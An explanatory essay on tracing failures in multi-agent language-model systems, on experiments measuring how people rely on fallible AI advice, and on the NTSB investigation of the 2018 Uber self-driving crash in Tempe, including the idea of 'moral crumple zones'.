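Language-model agents sometimes work in teams, in which one agent plans, another browses the web and a third opens files. The log of their work may run to a hundred steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could read the log of a team that gave a wrong answer and identify the agent and the step responsible.

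They use the counterfactual test to define a decisive error. An agent's mistake is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with all earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted. When a run contains several decisive errors, they name the earliest as the cause.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. People built one system by hand, and software assembled the rest. Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent and step at fault, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of combined work per failure. They sometimes had to open the websites an agent had visited to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed.

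The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o, then a widely used model. It named the right agent most often (53.5 per cent of the time) when given the whole log at once. It named the right step most often (14.2 per cent) when shown one step at a time until it reported a mistake. A third method, which repeatedly halved the log, usually scored between the other two.

Random guessing, averaged over the two kinds of system in the same way, would name the right agent about 21 per cent of the time and the right step about 12 per cent. The model was therefore much better than chance at finding the agent but barely better at finding the step. On the software-assembled systems' logs, which had at most ten steps, reading everything at once found the step less often than guessing. On the hand-built system's logs, which had up to 130 steps, no method used alone found the step in more than 9 per cent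 of cases, and all three came close to zero on the longest logs.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in the hand-built system. That may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first, but it would not help a user who wants to know why the system gave her a particular wrong answer.

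### Longer logs and disagreeing annotators

Newer models do better on these failures. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on Who&When using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30 to 36 per cent of cases. The two studies average their results differently, so the gain over 14.2 per cent is approximate.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues then tested the same methods on a harder set of 1,140 failures from tasks such as planning trips and repairing software. These logs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the mistake. In one, an agent recorded a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected an arithmetic error elsewhere in the budget but left the hotel total unchanged. The five methods found the exact step where the mistake occurred in only 3 to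 13 per cent of cases. The tasks also differ from those in Who&When, so the length of the logs may not fully explain the low accuracy.

A method designed for long logs reached 24.1 per cent. It summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then looks up the instruction the agent was following, to judge whether the agent made the mistake or inherited it. The method identified the responsible role in 51.1 per cent of cases, but always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3 per cent. A stronger model helped only a little. On a sample of 200 failures, the method found the step in 27 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 per cent with Kimi K3.

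People also disagreed about these logs. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the failures, and 294 failures received more than one independent label. Among pairs of labels for the same failure, 40.3 per cent identified the same step, while 38.1 per cent identified steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the final checks removed 60 of 1,200 cases because of unresolved ambiguity or other defects in the labels.

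A method that misses the official answer may thus have chosen a step that a careful human reader also chose, so the figure of 24.1 per cent reflects both the limits of the method and uncertainty about the correct answer. The ranking of the methods is more reliable. The researchers replaced the official answers on those 294 failures with randomly drawn labels from individual annotators, and the new method came first in all 10,000 draws.

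### Planted faults and disturbed inputs

Two other experiments from 2026 avoid human labels. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) plant faults in the material an agent reads, such as its instructions, knowledge base and tool descriptions. For example, a procedure might give an approval limit of $50,000 when the correct limit is now $25,000. They built 60 artificial logs of 2 to 16 steps, each ending with a dissatisfied user. Their method compares what the user expected with what the agent delivered, then traces the discrepancy back through the log to where it began.

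It found the exact place in 72.7 per cent of cases, with a margin of error from 59 to 85 per cent, and included the right place among its first three choices in 85 per cent. The 72.7 per cent figure is slightly puzzling, since no whole number of logs out of 60 gives it.

This is far better than the results on LongRCA Bench, but the task is easier because the logs are short and the user's complaint reveals what was wrong with the answer. The method also depends on the agent naming, in its written reasoning, the document it was following. The logs are artificial, so they don't measure how often a real agent names its true source in its reasoning.

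In a second stage, the method opens the documents and recommends a repair. Zhao, Misra and Pandey report that 82 per cent of the recommended repairs were effective, meaning that the method chose the right file and correctly chose between adding something and changing what was there. A repair could count as effective without anyone making it and running the agent again. For faults in the knowledge base, opening the files raised the share of cases in which the method chose the right kind of repair from 33 to 83 per cent. A log often looks the same whether a fact was missing or out of date, so records of the agent's behaviour need to be linked to the material it used.

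In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) test pipelines in which several models process an image in turn. The causes of the failures are not known in advance. In one pipeline, which inspects railways, a detector looks for objects such as signals and signs and passes some of them to specialised models that read them. SETA adds fog, snow or blur to an image, runs the pipeline on both versions and checks whether each model's output stays consistent. It counts a run as a failure if any model is inconsistent. Each model's share of the blame depends on how often it was inconsistent in the failed runs.

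Suppose the detector is inconsistent in 80 of 100 failed runs and the sign reader in 60. The detector then gets 80/140, or 57 per cent, of the blame, and the sign reader 43 per cent. But if the detector cropped the signs badly, the sign reader might have read them all correctly from good crops. Chowdhury and D'Souza accept that their scores show correlation and do not establish a cause.

As a check, the researchers used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers whose true accuracy they could measure. The estimates were within about two percentage points of the measured values. The researchers used them to identify the worst classifier but picked the wrong one, although the two lowest measured accuracies were almost equal, at 79.84 and 80.00 per cent. The three classifiers worked independently of each other, so the check could not show whether SETA can trace an error from one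 model to the next.

The four studies measure different things, and their percentages should not be read as a ranking:

| Study | Failures | How the researchers know the cause | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 from agent teams | Three experts agreed on it | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 from agents, with long logs | Students labelled it and experts reviewed disagreements | Role 51.1%, step 24.1% |
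| TRACE | 60 artificial logs | They planted it | Place in log 72.7%, file and type of repair 82% |
| SETA | Images altered by fog, snow, blur and similar effects | They do not know it | Shares of blame, with no accuracy to report |

### Is the earliest decisive error the cause?

Who&When and LongRCA Bench both label the earliest decisive error as the cause, which gives every failure a single answer to score against. Other labels are possible. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, one dataset marks the point when failure became inevitable, and another has separate labels for the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign.

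In a hypothetical team of agents that books trips, the planner misreads a budget of $1,000 as $2,000 at step 3. At step 20 the checker, which should compare the total with the customer's request, approves the booking without looking at the request. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so both pass the counterfactual test, and the rule attributes the failure to the planner.

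Suppose that over 1,000 trips the other agents make 50 mistakes that a working checker would catch, and 10 of these are misread budgets. Teaching the planner to read budgets would prevent 10 failures, while repairing the checker would prevent 50. A developer who always follows the rule when choosing which step to repair will fix the planner's mistakes one kind at a time and leave the checker as it is. A better way to choose repairs would be to label every decisive error and count the failures each repair would prevent.

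Whether an error counts as decisive also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, makes almost any early mistake decisive. If the planner misspells the hotel's name at step 2 and corrects it at step 4, the misspelling did no harm. But it would still count as the cause of the run's failure, because the run would succeed if step 2 were corrected and every later step were done properly. LongRCA Bench avoids this by excluding mistakes that the agents later corrected.

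Under the opposite reading, the later steps stay as they were unless the correction affects them. This creates a different problem when, for example, the planner gets both the budget and the dates wrong. The booking still fails if only one mistake is corrected, so neither counts as decisive. The earlier case of the missing blood result and the flat phone battery had the same structure, and investigators had to vary the conditions together.

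In both datasets, the annotators judged from the logs which mistake had been decisive. Rerunning the agents from the corrected step would test this more directly, but one run would not be enough because agents behave differently each time. If the agents fail in 70 per cent of runs that continue from the mistake and 20 per cent of runs that continue from the correction, the mistake raised the chance of failure by 50 percentage points. Causation is then a matter of degree, and two mistakes in the same log can be compared by how much each raised the chance of failure.

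The earliest visible mistake may also have an earlier cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which one planning error causes four visible defects, and uses a counterfactual test to separate a plausible cause from a symptom. The test works if somebody notices the planning error. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first component to fail a check may have received a subtly wrong input from an earlier component whose checks were too weak to catch it.

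A log of steps also leaves out some causes. LongRCA Bench accepts only recorded steps and roles as answers. If the designers of the booking team had not included a checker, the log would have no step for the missing check, and an annotator would have to blame the planner.

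## Experiments on how people rely on fallible systems

Even when developers know why a system fails, its users still have to recognise when it is wrong. Researchers study how well people do this by giving them advice from a system that makes mistakes and recording how they use the advice.

### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a participant makes a decision alone, sees the system's advice and then decides again. The experimenter knows the right answer. Psychologists first used this "judge-advisor" design to study how people take advice from other people. Some experimenters show the advice from the start, but then they can't tell whether a participant who agrees with it followed it or would have given the same answer anyway.

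Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours, whereas Lee and See's overtrust and distrust are attitudes.

Suppose a nurse predicts whether each of 100 patients will get worse, and the system's advice is right for 80 of them. She follows the advice for 70 of those 80 patients and for 15 of the other 20. Her under-reliance is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent, and her over-reliance is 15/20, or 75 per cent. Since there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice, so she makes 70 + 5 = 75 correct decisions.

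A nurse who followed all the advice would make 80 correct decisions, although her rate of over-reliance would be 100 per cent. A high rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't show that someone would do better by relying less.

### Three ways of counting

The two percentages also leave out what the nurse thought before she saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying the results, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Ten of the experiments used the first, ten the second and two the third. If the nurse's first decisions were right for 65 of the 100 patients, the three views might classify her results like this:

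| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Patients | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
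| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view counts 15 cases of over-reliance, but in ten of them the nurse had already made the same mistake, so the advice misled her only five times. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore covers only the patients for whom either the nurse or the system was right at first, but not both. She accepted the advice in 15 of the 25 cases (60 per cent) where it was right and she was wrong, and kept her own answer in 5 of the 10 cases (50 per cent) where she was right and it was wrong. This view leaves out the ten patients about whom both were wrong, even though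 the system's agreement may have discouraged her from thinking again.

The dominance view concerns whether the system's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Under this view, the term "over-reliance" covers even the 15 patients whom the advice helped her judge correctly, cases that count as successes under the other two views. Figures for over-reliance from different papers may therefore measure different things.

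Many of the experiments also report how often participants changed their answer after seeing the advice, but this measure alone does not separate improvements from mistakes. The nurse changed the answer for 20 patients, and 15 of those changes were improvements while five were mistakes.

### Relying too little and relying in the wrong cases

All these measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the nurse could not know when she decided. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare a participant with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the information available at the time. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the participant follows the advice when it differs from her own first decision:

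*γ* = Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ first decision).

The nurse and the system disagreed about 35 patients, and she followed the advice for 20 of them, so *γ* is 57 per cent.

Suppose the advice is wrong only when a patient's blood result is missing, as with system B, and the nurse can see which results are missing. An ideal user would follow the advice in the 25 disagreements where the result is present and keep her own answer in the other ten. The ideal level of reliance is therefore 25/35, or 71 per cent. By this definition the real nurse under-relies, even though she followed 75 per cent of the wrong advice.

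Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, which in this example are numbers of correct decisions:

- The baseline is 80, the better of the nurse's score alone and the system's score alone.
- The benchmark is 90, the ideal user's score. The framework lets her choose only between the first decision and the advice, so she still gets the ten patients wrong about whom both were wrong.
- The ideal user scores 85 if she has to follow the advice as often as the real nurse did, in 20 of the 35 disagreements. She then has to reject correct advice five times.
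- The real nurse scores 75.

The difference between 90 and 85 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too rarely or too often. The difference between 85 and 75 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10, which gives 0.5 and 1.0, so that losses can be compared across experiments with different tasks and rewards.

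The two losses need different remedies. If the hospital persuaded the nurse to accept a random five of the 15 pieces of advice she rejected, she would gain fewer than two correct decisions on average. Learning to check for missing blood results could gain her ten, even if she followed the advice just as often as before. Laws that require human oversight also depend on whether the overseer can tell good advice from bad.

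Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, from 2021, participants answered questions from the US law school entrance test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The participants did better with the system than either did alone. Explanations made them more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the advice more often than an ideal user would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

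In another of the experiments, participants tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The system alone did better than the participants in almost every condition. Even an ideal user could hardly have improved on it, so an experiment like this can't show much about how people and systems complement each other.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal user could have known. The main calculations assume that this user could learn the right choice for every case in the data, including those whose outcomes depended on luck. This exaggerates how well anyone could have done, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

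### Knowing why an aid might fail

One way to try to help people reject wrong advice is to explain why a system makes mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this with students at Cameron University in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. The students looked at slides of terrain at the Fort Sill army base and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

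The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who received an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The explanation thus kept students from rejecting a good aid because of a few errors, but it also made errors seem excusable in an aid they should not have trusted. Knowing why an aid errs helps people detect its errors only if they can tell from the reason which slides it is likely to get wrong. For example, someone told that "poor light sometimes confuses the aid" can check the light, but being told that "no detector is perfect" doesn't help her identify those slides.

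### Failures that people can learn to predict

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can discover for themselves when a system fails. Online workers played a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line, and a system called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct answer. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80 per cent chance of being right.

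The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so the workers could not learn to do the task themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. After some mistakes she learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, but then she lost money on small blue ones. At about the 45th object, after one more mistake, she realised that colour was irrelevant, and she made hardly any wrong choices after that.

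Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's failures than when two were needed. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

How consistently Marvin failed also mattered. In some versions, it made mistakes only on objects that fitted the pattern, but not on all of them. Workers gradually learned to make the best choice, although they found it harder when Marvin was wrong on only 70 per cent of those objects. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that did not, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

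The payments may partly explain that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer earns an average of only 1 cent when it has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 4 cents when it is certain to be right. Workers who wanted to avoid a loss of 16 cents had little reason to accept.

Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded those in the bottom quarter by performance to remove people who were not trying. This may also have excluded participants who tried but never found the pattern, which would make learning look easier than it was. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors, so the evidence on this question is still limited.

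The findings nevertheless suggest another reason to prefer system B to system A, whose errors are random, because a nurse can learn to distrust system B when a blood result is missing. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between models consider how easily users can learn when each one fails, even if this means choosing a slightly less accurate model. They also cite their earlier finding that updating to a more accurate model can make the person and system together perform worse if the new model introduces errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

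*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a model on different groups of cases and tell users how well it does on each, so that users don't have to learn every pattern of error by making mistakes. For example, a hospital could tell its nurses that the alarm misses one in three deteriorating patients over 80. This is more useful than a general account of how a model can go wrong, because the nurses can see which patients are over 80. The method works only for groups the developers thought to test.

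In the experiment on hotel reviews, participants who learned the system's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should show how the system's advice relates to the truth, whereas most current tools show only how the system arrived at its advice.

### Explanations of individual decisions

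Most research on explanations looks at those that explain a single output, for example by listing the readings that raised a patient's score. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, such an explanation can't help an ideal user, because she could work out everything in it from the case and the advice. Real users may have missed something, so an explanation could help them if it is correct.

In their review of experiments, Raees and Papangelis report that explanations based on similar examples or important features had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing the system's uncertainty. They report better results for explanations presented as a logical deduction, for second opinions, and for "cognitive forcing", which is designing the system so that users have to think before they accept its advice.

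This part of the review sorts interventions by the direction of their effect, without combining effect sizes as a meta-analysis would. Most of its conclusions rest on one to three experiments. "No effect" could also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a system that combined several types of input. Some saw a single recommendation, and others saw the advice broken down by type of input. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in the first group and by 3.8 points in the second.

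Explanations made participants more inclined to follow the advice, but the researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between correct and incorrect advice. The estimated difference was 0.143 with a standard error of 0.165, which is compatible with no difference or with a moderate one in either direction. Appropriate reliance can rise overall even if people get no better at recognising mistakes. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and people become 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, they gain four correct decisions and lose one, so appropriate reliance rises by 3 points. With a system that is right only half the time, the same change would produce no net gain.

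*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions shown alone with predictions shown with different kinds of explanation written by a language model. The reported statistics imply that about 316 people took part, in four groups. Participants relied on the system more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came from cases in which it was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. The kind of explanation accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in response times, mainly because participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer. Their decisions were not noticeably more accurate, perhaps because they spent the extra time reading the explanation rather than checking the answer.

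*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) extends the standard experiment so that participants first decide alone, then see the prediction, and finally see the explanation. This separates the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The paper concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

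### Advice in a conversation

In the standard experiment, the system gives one piece of advice, which is either right or wrong. But people who use language models often ask several questions, accept part of an answer and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that someone may accept a model's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, which makes it unclear whether they relied on the model. An early suggestion may also influence how they think about the problem for the rest of the conversation, even if they never adopt it.

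Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text people keep, how their reliance changes from one exchange to the next, and whether they check sources. Researchers could also plant errors in a model's answers and count how many people accept them. For personal advice, which often has no agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest following people for days or weeks to see whether they achieved what they wanted. They accept that direct evidence of over-reliance on language models is still limited, and attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures.

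### Professionals and people who did not choose the system

Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated system. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly members of the public or online workers. A novice who judges a defendant's risk of rearrest for a small payment may have no relevant knowledge and little reason to make an effort. In some of the experiments, participants over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more to them.

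Professionals do not always do better. They know more about the cases, which should help them notice bad advice, but they may also be too confident in their own judgement. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise lean more heavily on advice as tasks get harder, but their review also lists domain knowledge, on the basis of one experiment, among the influences that made reliance less appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that a language model had invented. This single incident shows that professionals can over-rely, but not how often they do.

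Laboratory systems also make far more mistakes than most hospitals would accept. A participant who makes 20 decisions with a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will see about four errors, perhaps within half an hour. A nurse with eight patients, each scored hourly, receives 96 scores in a 12-hour shift. If one score in 10,000 is wrong, she will see a wrong score about once every 104 shifts and may never learn that it was wrong, so she has almost no chance to discover a pattern in the errors the way Marvin's users did. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as systems improve, because the wrong answers will also be more convincing.

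Most experiments are too short to show how reliance develops over time. After several years with the alarm, nurses may become worse at noticing deterioration without it. They would then be right to rely on it more, because their own judgement would be worse. A measure that compares the nurse with the system could record this as more appropriate reliance, even if patients were no safer.

Participants in these experiments can reject the advice, but workers sometimes can't. If hospital policy requires a nurse to answer every alarm, her response rate reflects the policy more than her judgement. In that case, the manager who wrote the policy may be the person whose reliance on the alarms matters most.

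Patients do not choose whether to follow the advice, and the experiments do not include them as decision-makers. A patient who goes untreated is harmed equally whether the nurse followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. The average results do not show which patients the mistakes affect. For example, two nurses could each make 75 correct decisions out of 100, with the same reliance and discrimination losses, even if one nurse's 25 mistakes affected patients of all ages and the other's affected only patients over 80.

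## What incident investigations could establish

In an experiment, researchers know which answers were wrong and often why. After an accident, investigators start from the harm and have to work back to its causes using whatever records survive, and the people who hold those records may not want to share them.

### A death in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with an experimental driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

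The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that looks for the probable causes of transport accidents. The agency does not assign blame, and the law prohibits using its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

The investigators had plenty of records. Uber's system had stored what its sensors detected, how it classified each object and what it planned to do, and a camera had filmed the operator. Volvo's equipment recorded the car's movements separately, so the investigators could check some of Uber's data against it. They also had the log of the tablet that operators used to make notes, the records of a video-streaming service, and Uber's training and disciplinary files.

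The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the end, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
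| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its past positions with a "goal" typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the data that would have shown Herzberg moving steadily across the road.

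The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

Keeping the past positions might not have been enough. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, whenever the software kept a classification long enough to use some past positions, it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

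The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted her. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

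These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wait mattered. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, up to a limit of 7 m/s². A car braking this way loses ½ × 5 × *t*² metres per second in *t* seconds, or about 8.5 mph in the time available. If the car had started braking at once, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed the braking to increase four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. So the limit on how quickly the braking could increase probably mattered more than the wait. Neither would have mattered if the software had predicted her path a few seconds earlier.

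### What would have prevented the crash

The Volvo had its own emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to resolve conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, also tested a real car of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

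An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The investigators estimated that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

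That estimate depended on how much a person could have seen, which the film of the road understated. Herzberg appears in the film only about two seconds before the impact, so anyone who had only the film might have concluded that no driver could have stopped. But when police drove the same car slowly along the road at the same time of night, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

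What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. She told the investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its log shows that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. The streaming records do not establish where she was looking, and the phone she had put in the console was out of the camera's view. She was not watching the road in either version, but if her lawyers were right, her work was part of the distraction.

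Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company's training included practice in responding to them. Uber had therefore prepared its operators for a hazard that its software did not allow for, and it relied on them to handle it.

Uber had also made the operators' job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, because a new tablet made note-taking easier and the change let the company run more cars. The NTSB points to decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, which would have given her little reason to expect trouble on the next trip.

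Managers could have discovered the problem by watching the videos of their operators, but they seldom did. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division had no safety department. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

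### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement, but investigators could not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

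Either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so the counterfactual test does not explain why the investigators ranked the operator's inattention above the lack of working brakes. The evidence for some other factors is weaker. Tests and simulations support the claim about the brakes, but nobody could test whether a second person in the car would have noticed Herzberg or kept Vasquez off her phone. It is hard even to specify the alternative to a factor as broad as "inadequate safety culture".

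The records give the least information about the part of the system that learned from data. They show the time of each classification to a tenth of a second, but not why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. In one passage, the investigators attribute the mistake to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, they acknowledge that the software could recognise pedestrians and note that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. Neither passage identifies anything in the training or the sensor data that an engineer could correct.

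Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then the company had changed how the software used past positions, what goals it assigned to pedestrians and how it braked, along with other parts of the system. The simulation is evidence that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which were necessary.

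When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The company also set up an independent safety department. Near the crash site, the city of Tempe put rocks in place of a decorative brick path that crossed the central reservation and looked like a walkway.

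### The moral crumple zone

The criminal case had a narrower result than the investigation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. They had declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. WSIU quotes a prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that such a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

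*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used the Tempe crash as an example before the final findings were available. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for an accident they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the recurrent blockage that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

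Her other example, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, shows how the rules for approving a system can produce the same effect. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not respond correctly. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does that and the aircraft still crashes, then by that standard only the pilot can have failed. Research on handovers suggests that people respond badly when they have to take control in an emergency, but the certification covers only the autopilot.

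Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The machine indicated that it had delivered no dose, so its operators could not have known what was happening. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for an explanation before investigators have one. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

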